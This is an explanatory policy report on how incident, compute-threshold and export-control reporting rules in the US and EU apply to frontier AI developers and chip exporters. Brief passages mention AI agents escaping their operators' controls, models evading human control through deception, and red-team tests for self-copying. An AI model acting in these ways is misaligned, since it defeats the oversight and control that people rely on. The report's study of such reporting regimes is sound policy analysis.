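# Critical-infrastructure and export-control reporting: how far it reaches frontier AI capabilities

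## What would it mean to require a report of an AI capability?

Critical-infrastructure reporting and export-control reporting are two long-established ways for a government to learn what private companies are doing. Critical-infrastructure rules require firms that run power grids, hospitals, banks or water supplies to tell an authority when something goes seriously wrong, such as a cyberattack or a long outage. Export-control rules require firms that want to send sensitive goods abroad to apply for licences and keep records of what they sold and to whom. Legislators wrote most of these rules without AI in mind, but the rules still affect AI companies because those companies depend on export-controlled chips and sell their services to hospitals and banks.

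A report of an AI capability would tell an authority that a model has become able to do a certain thing, such as break into a well-defended network without human help, whether or not anyone has used it for that. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should carry out its AI law, describes an evidence dilemma. Regulating too early may entrench bad policy, but regulating too late leaves the public exposed, and the companies hold much of the expertise that would help decide the timing. Requiring companies to hand over evidence is one way out of this dilemma, which gives governments a reason to want capability reports. As of December 2026, however, binding rules mostly reach AI indirectly, through incidents, sales and amounts of computing.

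### Frontier models, compute and thresholds

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as the flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. As newer models improve, a model can drop out of the category without changing. Definitions also differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes any model no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, while the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares a model with those that have been in wide use for at least twelve months. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) collects the rival definitions, including the view that the phrase is just hype, and concludes that no agreed definition exists. Relative definitions create a practical problem in law because a company cannot tell whether the law covers it without measuring its model against everyone else's.

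Legislators have therefore reached for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. California's line stands at 10²⁶ of them, and the count takes in later fine-tuning as well as the first round of training, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained soon after the law passed. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,000 years to get there. A hundred thousand such chips, running flat out, would need less than two weeks. (FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, which is a speed and not a total. The two are easy to confuse: CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from a Washington think tank, glosses the training thresholds as a speed.)

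Compute measures what went into a model, so finding out what the model can do requires a capability evaluation. Testers give the model tasks, often with tools and a time limit, and record how many it completes. A hacking task might be to find and exploit a flaw in a practice network. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which some duty or safeguard applies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework built on thresholds they chose themselves. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how crossing one of these thresholds triggers stronger security and tighter limits on release.

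Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It has no agreed test and no legal definition. A capability threshold can cover a single ability, such as hacking, but a claim of AGI covers nearly all abilities at once.

### Rules for an industry and rules for developers

Sector-specific rules apply to an industry or a kind of transaction, such as banking or the export of controlled items, so they reach an AI company only when it is in that industry or makes that kind of deal. General AI laws apply to developers because they develop AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Both laws impose duties only on model developers. An earlier California bill that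 failed, SB 1047, would also have covered auditors and the firms that supply computing power, according to CSIS.

One company can fall under both a rule about incidents and a rule about capabilities, but different facts trigger each. Suppose criminals knock out a developer's cloud service that hospitals rely on. A sector rule may well require a report of the outage. Suppose that in the same week the developer's newest model turns out to be able to carry out the same attack by itself. That capability is not an attack on the service, so a rule about attacks on services would not require a report of it.

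Some writers would close the gap by making frontier AI a sector of its own. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups it with civilian nuclear power, aviation and riskier life-science research as "security-critical" industries, and proposes mandatory reports of incidents after a model's release. That would settle who has to report, but it would not extend reporting to capabilities that have not yet caused an incident.

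### The six parts of a reporting duty

Any reporting rule must specify who reports, what triggers the duty, what the report must contain, who receives it, how soon it is due, and the penalty for not sending it. For example, when a worker dies in an accident at work, US law requires the employer to notify the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within eight hours. The employer must give the name of the business, the place and time of the accident, the names of the victims, a contact person and a short account of what happened. An employer who fails to report risks a fine, which can exceed $16,000 for an ordinary violation and reach about ten times that for a wilful one.

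This works because the facts are hard to dispute. Everybody knows who the employer is, a death either occurred or didn't, and the employer learns of it without anyone having to look for it.

Each part of OSHA's rule on reporting deaths is harder to apply to an AI capability. The developer is the obvious one to report, but another company may have fine-tuned the model or connected it to the tools that make it dangerous. The deadline could run from the first success in a test, from a second team's confirmation of the result, or from a manager's signed finding that the model has crossed a threshold, and these may be weeks apart. A useful report of a hacking ability also comes close to describing how to hack. Penalties raise the worst problem. A model can have a capability for months before anyone tests for it, so a company that must report what it finds, and is penalized for reporting late,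 has a reason not to look. A duty to report capabilities therefore needs a duty to test for them, which OSHA's rule does not need for deaths.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, along seven dimensions. Several match the six parts above, but Wei and Heim add the system's purpose, the reporter's confidentiality and what the recipient does afterwards. Purpose matters because learning from mistakes depends on candour, which the prospect of a fine discourages. Wei and Heim found few systems that manage both learning and punishment, and suggest that a government wanting both may have to build two systems.

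They also set out a scale of how far a risk has progressed. The stages are a hazard, which is a condition of the system itself; a situation, in which the hazard comes into contact with the outside world; a near miss; and actual harm. Only near misses and harms count as incidents. A dangerous capability is a hazard, so an incident-reporting law, however strict, does not require anyone to report it unless the law adds a separate requirement for capabilities.

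### What can set the duty off

A trigger is the fact that makes a reporting duty apply. It does more than any other part of the duty to determine what a government learns. The four kinds relevant here are an event, a transaction, an amount of computing, and a capability.

Events are the oldest and simplest subject of reporting requirements. An event has a date and leaves evidence that investigators can argue over afterwards. Drafters can broaden the category a little. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary federal guidance from October 2026 that covers both near misses and incidents in which an AI agent escapes its operator's controls. But something must still have happened, or almost happened, before there is anything to report.

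Export control relies on transactions, which have two parties and usually an invoice, and which a government can hold up until the seller produces the paperwork. In AI, the relevant transactions are sales of advanced chips and, increasingly, remote rentals of them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centres. Records of such transactions show who has computing power, but not what AI capabilities result from it.

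Reporting requirements triggered by an amount have a long history outside AI. An American plant that stores 10,000 pounds or more of most hazardous chemicals must file a yearly inventory with state and local emergency authorities, whether or not anything has leaked. Compute thresholds apply the same idea to AI training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a paper that calls for an international "pause button" on AI, argues for counting operations because the number is objective and a regulator can act on it early. A developer has to budget for computing before training begins, so it knows well in advance whether it will cross the threshold.

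The weakness of a compute threshold is that compute is only a proxy for capability, and it becomes a worse one every year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months, a rate at which it would grow tenfold, the gap between the European and American thresholds, in about twenty months. It adds that developers report their own compute figures and that there is no independent technical means of checking them. Better methods also let developers get the same capability from less compute. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, fell below California's threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. The compute a model uses when it runs can also raise its performance considerably, and *Beyond Training* (2026)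 shows that no existing threshold counts it. That paper still regards training compute as a useful first screen, which seems about right.

A statute can use a numerical threshold to determine who must report rather than when. SB 53 uses compute and revenue to determine which companies it covers, and those companies must then report when an incident occurs. A reader who sees "10²⁶" in the text could easily mistake the law for a compute-reporting rule.

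A capability trigger would directly target what worries people, but it is much the hardest kind to write. A rule covering models "able to carry out cyberattacks unaided" would have to specify the sort of target, the cost of the attack, and how often it must succeed. A model that gets in once in a hundred tries is harmless or alarming depending on how many tries it has. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that using more computing when a model runs can improve its results, so two honest testers with different budgets may put the same model on opposite sides of a threshold. Testers also find only what they think to look for, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* raises as an objection to using evaluations as the main trigger for a pause. A court can check a count of operations if it has the records, but it would need expert witnesses to decide whether a model is dangerous, and the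 experts would disagree.

A capability trigger is still possible, and people have drafted several. Anthropic promised to notify the US government when a model needed more than the company's second level of protection, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), but it has since rewritten that policy. While SB 53 was still a bill, a California Assembly committee drafted amendments that would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded capability thresholds in their own safety protocols. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 created a category of "covered frontier models", defined by a classified threshold of cyber ability, but disclosing them is voluntary, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains. In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted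 three serious bills in Congress that would set up a federal system of evaluations, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, but none of the three is law.

A fifth possibility is to make the duty depend on a declared status, so that obligations begin when a developer or an agency announces that AGI has arrived. Some areas of law work this way. When a court declares a company bankrupt, for example, a series of duties begins that day. But bankruptcy has a statutory test and a judge with the authority to apply it, and AGI has neither. The nearest thing in American politics is a ban on "superintelligence" that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). To enforce such a ban, somebody would have to decide which systems qualify.

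### "Super intelligence" as an official name

The word refers to one type of AI in that proposal, but in US executive branch papers it now means AI of any kind. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". A week earlier, Trump had complained that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

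The order, reprinted in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, renames artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" (SI). SI covers exactly the technologies that federal statute already calls artificial intelligence, which include any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so a simple spam filter probably qualifies. Agencies need not alter older regulations or contracts, so both names will remain in use for years. The order puts no duty on companies and carries no penalty, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) stresses. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new statutory definition, but only Congress can enact one.

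In the field, superintelligence means a still theoretical AI that surpasses people in every domain. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes the president's choice of the term as a rebranding of AI with an existing term of art. In the October guidance, a "super intelligence control incident" means, as Hoefer explains, that an AI agent took significant actions nobody had instructed and, in doing so, compromised the limits its operator had set. The agent need not be smarter than a person, although the alarming phrase could easily suggest that it is.

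The table sorts the main regimes by trigger. The EU's AI Act appears twice because different parts of it have different triggers.

| Trigger | Main regimes |
|---|---|
| Event | **US:** Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA); California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027). **EU:** NIS2 Directive; Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA); AI Act. **UK:** Network and Information Systems Regulations |
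| Transaction | **US:** Export Administration Regulations (EAR); Commerce Department interim rule of 16 November 2026 |
| Amount of computing | **EU:** AI Act. **US:** Executive Order 14110 (rescinded January 2025) |
| Capability | **US:** Executive Order 14409 (voluntary). **Companies:** developers' own safety frameworks (voluntary) |
| Declared status | None |

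## How has the United States used training compute as a trigger for reporting?

From October 2023 to January 2025, US policy was to collect regular, compulsory reports from companies that trained very large AI models. Companies were required to report based on how much compute they used for training. The government had conducted one mandatory survey and proposed a regulation when a new president revoked the order behind the policy. No other federal plan of this kind has progressed as far.

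### Executive Order 14110 and the power to survey industry

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to require information from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that also runs export controls, took on this work. Its later proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), repeated the order's definition. The model must be useful in many settings and have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. It must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear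 weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that refuses dangerous requests still counts if it has the underlying ability.

That definition is based on capability, so nobody could apply it without first testing the model. The order therefore told Commerce to set technical conditions and supplied provisional ones to use in the meantime. A training run of more than 10²⁶ operations would trigger the reporting duty. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The drafters evidently accepted that an amount of computing that is harmless in one field may be worrying in another.

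A president needs a statute to compel private companies to answer questions, and the drafters chose the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950. The Act lets the president demand information and reports from anyone "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and this expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. President Obama delegated the power to Commerce in 2012, and Commerce passed it on to BIS. A typical BIS survey asks manufacturers about their workforce, suppliers, finances and research. The maximum fine for refusing is $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), which is less than an employer risks for an ordinary failure to report a death at work. (The statute also allows up to a year in prison for a wilful refusal.)

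BIS sent its first AI survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, reports that the major AI developers and computing providers had submitted their first answers by September 2024. The answers are confidential, and the DPA forbids the government to publish them unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence.

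### What BIS proposed in September 2024

On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed to turn the one-off survey into a quarterly reporting requirement. A training run of more than 10²⁶ operations would have triggered it. So would acquiring, building or coming to possess a computing cluster that could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and whose machines exchanged data at more than 300 gigabits a second. The networking condition was included because chips that train one model together must constantly swap intermediate results, so fast links distinguish a training cluster from a warehouse of unconnected servers. The order's provisional version had set the networking speed at 100 gigabits a second and counted only machines in a single data centre.

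The duty covered American companies and their foreign branches, and also individuals and universities. It would have worked like this:

1. By the 15th of January, April, July and October, the company emails BIS a notification of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it plans for the next six months.
2. BIS replies with detailed questions, which the company must answer within 30 days.
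3. If an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to fix it. If BIS wants something clarified, the company has seven.
4. A company with nothing further to report must still write in each quarter to confirm that, until it has done so seven times in a row.

The questions had to cover training under way or planned, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to cover who owned and held the model's weights (the file of learned parameters, which is all a thief needs to run the model) and how the company guarded them. BIS would also have asked for the results of red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response. The final topic was anything else related to safety, reliability or national security.

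Although compute was the trigger, the red-team results would have made this a capability report. BIS listed tests of whether the model makes it easier for non-state groups to develop biological weapons, and whether it can find software flaws and write code to exploit them, use software tools to influence real or virtual events, or copy or spread itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) quotes Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, as saying that the reports would help the government "understand the capabilities and security of our most advanced AI systems".

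But the proposed text did not require companies to run any tests, so a developer that had never checked whether its model could help with bioweapons could truthfully have answered that it had no results. The reports would also have been slow. Suppose a red team discovered on 16 April that a model could break into networks by itself. If the company had filed its spring notification the day before, its next one would be due on 15 July, and its answers to BIS's questions would be due in mid-August, four months after the discovery.

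BIS expected the rule to affect between zero and 15 companies and to require about 5,000 hours of work a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time, which is too little to be a serious objection for companies that spend billions on data centres.

### How much computing is 10²⁶ operations?

A developer can estimate a model's training compute with a short formula:

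training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To process one token, the computer does roughly two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. BIS also counted a combined multiply-and-add as two operations. To learn from the token, the computer then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

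Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or 1.02 × 10²⁶, operations, just over the reporting threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, it would take 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations and the developer would not have to report it, although no test could reliably tell the two models apart.

The formula counts only active parameters, because many large models send each token through only a small part of the network, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. The table applies the formula to two models, using their developers' published figures.

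| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 102% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% |

Both fall below the threshold, which is consistent with BIS's statement in the Federal Register that the threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". The rule was meant for the next generation of models.

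The cluster threshold follows from the training threshold. A cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations a second would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶. Real clusters reach perhaps 40 per cent of their theoretical speed during training, so a month is more realistic. BIS would therefore have learned from the cluster reports who could train a reportable model in about a month, whether or not they intended to. However, the proposal did not specify whether to count operations with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Chips typically do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers, so the same cluster could be above or below the threshold depending on which figure its owner took from the chip maker's data sheet.

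### BIS's reasons and the objections

Because BIS was relying on a defence statute, it had to give defence reasons. It argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers, signals equipment and security software were already building AI into their products and would need the most advanced models to keep up with foreign rivals. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies could supply such models, and whether it should encourage more to do so. It also needed to know whether the models were reliable enough for uses where an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. BIS also wanted warning of dangerous abilities that adversaries might exploit, so that the government could prepare for them or make sure developers guarded against theft.

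These are fairly good reasons for collecting information, but they do not explain why the trigger should be a number of operations. BIS mostly addressed that by pointing to the order, inviting comments on the thresholds and promising to update them as the technology advanced. It did note one practical advantage, which is that the rule would not affect small firms because only rich technology companies can afford that much computing.

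Omaar (2024) criticised the thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, a submission for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology. The objection to using compute is a strong one. DeepSeek-V3 was among the strongest models in the world when it came out, yet the table shows that training it took only about one-thirtieth of the compute that would require an American company to report.

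Other opponents disputed the legal basis. In March 2024, a House subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI". A common complaint was that Congress wrote the DPA to keep factories supplying the military, and that Biden was using it to supervise a new industry. BIS had a reasonable textual answer, since the Act defines national defence broadly enough to include homeland security, and the power to gather information does not depend on an emergency. That answer is more convincing for whether a model is reliable enough for a missile launcher, which is plainly a defence matter, than for whether it can copy itself. Self-copying is a safety question first, and BIS had to connect it to defence through what adversaries might do. The rule never took effect, so no court had to decide the issue.

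### What became of the rule and of the DPA

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, as his party's platform had promised. BIS does not appear to have published a final version of its proposed rule, and the proposal is not binding without one. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the proposal as not finalized two months before the revocation. In February 2026, FR Tracker's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an unofficial index, still had no final rule attached. Neither is an official record, but BIS would have had to publish a final rule in the Federal Register, where the affected companies and their lawyers would almost certainly have noticed it. The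 revocation also makes a final rule less likely, because the proposal was meant to carry out the order.

The DPA's survey power comes from Congress, so Trump's revocation did not affect it. Like most of the Act, however, it will expire unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few permanent sections, and the section containing the survey power is not among them.

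Congress has recently renewed the Defense Production Act only for short periods. The Act lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it in November, but only until 30 January 2026. The annual defence act then extended it to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, updated 2026). The latest extension, in section 2004 of the stopgap spending bill H.R. 6500, runs to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed the bill on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026).

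At the start of December 2026, the power is still in force but expires within days. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), an analysis from late October, expected Congress to deal with the deadline through a large year-end package, another short extension, possibly into January or March 2027, or a combination of the two. The DPA will lapse unless whatever passes extends it. A separate bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031 and raise the maximum fine for ignoring a demand for information to $100,000. Its House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version. If the power is renewed, a president could use it on AI developers again.

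### Investors in China and foreign cloud customers

Two other federal measures from the same period also used training compute, but neither would have made a developer report on its own model.

| Measure | Compute threshold | Who reports | About whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal (September 2024) | 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster above 10²⁰ a second | Developer or cluster owner | Itself |
| Treasury outbound investment rule (in force since January 2025) | Report above 10²³; ban above 10²⁵, or 10²⁴ for mainly biological data | American investor | A Chinese AI company |
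| Commerce cloud proposal (January 2024) | For Commerce to set; provisionally 10²⁶ | American cloud provider | A foreign customer |

The Treasury rule restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI. An American who buys into a company developing an AI system above the lower compute threshold must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal, with details of the parties, the transaction and the technology. Above the higher threshold, the investment is illegal. If the system is intended for certain uses, such as military ones, the notification duty or the ban can apply at lower levels of compute. The investor must make reasonable enquiries but does not have to test anything.

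DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which falls between the notification and prohibition thresholds. Going by compute alone, an American fund that bought shares in its developer in early 2025 would have had to tell the Treasury but could have kept the shares. If a less efficient Chinese company had used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a worse model, the rule would have barred the same fund from investing in it. The rule therefore penalizes inefficiency, which presumably wasn't the Treasury's concern.

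In December 2025, Congress gave the programme its own statutory basis in the same defence act that extended the DPA. The new law adds Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and the Maduro regime in Venezuela to the countries covered, and extends the programme to hypersonic weapons and supercomputing. The Treasury has 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations. The 2024 thresholds apply until those regulations replace them.

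The cloud proposal addressed foreign developers that cannot buy advanced American chips but may be able to rent them over the internet. In January 2024, Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and to report within 15 days of learning of a transaction that could let a foreigner train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The report would have named the customer and given the estimated number of operations, the expected dates of the training run and the security around the weights. The definition of such a model also described abilities, such as finding software flaws or running scams, and left Commerce to convert them into technical conditions. Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office.

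A cloud provider can't easily judge a customer's model, but it can use its own invoices to calculate the most computation the customer could have done, without looking at the customer's data. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. It would be harder for the provider to tell whether the customer was training one model, training many small ones or answering questions from the public. A customer could also pass 10²⁶ operations by moving a partly trained model between four providers and renting that many chips from each for a month, and no provider would see more than about a quarter of the total.

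### Where compute and capability come apart

*What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a note by the law firm Jenner & Block, calls the order's compute threshold a proxy for capability. The threshold made sense in 2023, when the most reliable way to improve a language model was to make it bigger and train it on more text. Since then, better training methods and the computing a model uses when it runs have weakened the link between training compute and capability.

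*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods had been halving the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace has held, a developer in December 2026 could use less than 4 × 10²⁴ operations to match the performance that 10²⁶ would have achieved in October 2023. But the plausible range for each halving is about five to fourteen months, which puts the December 2026 figure anywhere from about 5 × 10²³ to 1.5 × 10²⁵. A regulator who wanted to lower the threshold in step with progress would therefore not know by how much. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model inherits some of the large one's ability, but the formula counts only the small model's own training.

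Two OpenAI models show how much run-time computing can matter. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it called its largest model so far. GPT-4.5 solved 37 per cent of the problems on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small and cheap model that reasons at length before it answers, solved 87 per cent. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but a training-compute threshold set to catch only the larger one would have missed o3-mini, despite its higher score.

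Much of the training behind such reasoning models takes place after the first round, when the model practises on problems and learns from its successes. The BIS text defined training broadly enough to include this practice, but its trigger was a single "training run" above 10²⁶ operations, and it did not specify whether a developer should add the stages together. A company that used 7 × 10²⁵ operations on the first round and the same again on practice could have argued that it had done two runs, neither reportable.

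A compute threshold can also catch harmless models. The BIS trigger applied to any AI model, so a huge weather or video model would have set it off. The developer would only have had to send an email and answer some questions, whereas the same mistake under the Treasury's rule would prohibit an investment. Using compute to choose whom to question is much easier to defend than using it to decide what is legal, since the questions can reveal that a model is harmless.

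Questions cannot correct for models below the threshold, however, because nobody asks about them. BIS planned to update its numbers as conditions changed, and said this might limit how many more companies the rule would reach. That implies raising the threshold as computing gets cheaper. But better training methods are a reason to lower it, because they make dangerous abilities achievable with less compute. A regulator cannot do both, so it would have to choose between keeping the number of reporting companies small and tying the threshold to a fixed level of danger.

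## What must companies report when they export AI chips or rent out computing power?

BIS has long collected information about the chips used to train AI, though it never received the quarterly reports on AI training that it proposed in 2024. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a company that wants to send an advanced AI chip abroad must establish what the chip is, who will use it and for what. It gives some of this information to the government and keeps the rest on file. BIS changed these rules in January 2026 to make some sales to China easier in exchange for more disclosure, and again in November to regulate foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

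### The ordinary paperwork

The exporter begins by classifying the item. The regulations list sensitive goods, software and technology, each under a five-character Export Control Classification Number. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. A further letter narrows the category, so the most powerful data-centre chips are 3A090.a. Exporters normally classify their own products from the specifications. The classification, destination, buyer and intended use together determine whether the exporter needs a licence.

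A company that needs an export license applies for it online. The application names the buyer, the final user and anyone who handles the goods in between, and gives the quantity, value and intended use. Sometimes the buyer must also sign a statement about what it will do with the goods. The paperwork is fairly light. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) estimates that an ordinary application takes just under 30 minutes and the electronic filing for each export takes three. Exporters must also keep their records for five years, so an investigator can ask for them long after the goods have left.

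Some exports do not need a licence if they meet the conditions of an exception, which may include filing a report. In 2024, for example, one exception covered certain chips that were not for data centres. To use it for exports to China, an exporter had to notify BIS and wait 25 days, according to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 743* also requires exporters of certain listed items to file reports twice a year. These reports help the United States keep its commitments under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about forty countries on exports of arms and sensitive technology. Each report gives the classification number, the number of units and the country of destination, according to the copy of the regulation in Chan Robles' *15 C.F.R. Part 743*. Officials can also visit a buyer to check whether the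 goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. They made one such check in June 2025 at Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

### Testing chips before they go to China

Before 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse any application to export chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. Since 15 January 2026, it has considered these applications case by case, provided that the chip's total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power, is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

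In return, the exporter must disclose much more than usual. It must say how many of the chips it has shipped to American customers, and show that the chips it sells to China and Macau have, in total, no more than half the computing power of those American shipments. It must also show that the exports will not delay American orders, and describe the security at the building where the chips will go. If the buyer plans to rent the chips out over the internet, the exporter must list the intended remote users from China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, including foreign subsidiaries of companies from those places. The exporter doesn't deal with these users, so it has to get their names from the buyer.

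An independent laboratory must also check every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal, and it may test a sample from each batch. It measures the chip's TPP, memory and connection speed (the rule's term for these is "technical capabilities and functions"). The rule does not require any test of what a model trained on the chip can do.

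The January rule does mention models in one place. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the weights of models trained on the chips will go only to recipients named in the application, unless BIS agrees otherwise. The exporter must also verify that military users will not get remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. These requirements concern who receives a model, so they apply equally to a weather model and to one that can break into a power grid.

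### Renting instead of buying

In October 2023, BIS stopped Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls by buying chips for data centres in third countries. It did not make clear whether they could rent chips that somebody else had installed there. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), chip demand then fell in China and rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, because data centres in those countries could serve Chinese customers. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

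The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tries to close this route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which means it took effect before the public could comment. BIS released it on 16 November 2026, it came into force three days later, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale's lawyers read that as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue it.

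A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to a restricted company. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore restricted. BIS decides applications case by case.

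If a data centre starts renting that much computing to a restricted company after its chips are delivered, BIS will treat the change of use as a new transfer, and the owner or operator will need a licence even if it played no part in importing the chips. Data centres that were already doing this before the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

The rule exempts computing that a customer uses only for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. A system that generates text, images or any other new content does not qualify. The supplier must still file a report that identifies the customer, the total processing performance (TPP) provided and the checks it made. Katten warns that the rule's introduction contradicts the exemption by suggesting that operators of recommender systems will also need a licence after 90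 days.

The customer checks depend on what the supplier "knows", which could reward suppliers for not asking. BIS addresses this by requiring the supplier to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

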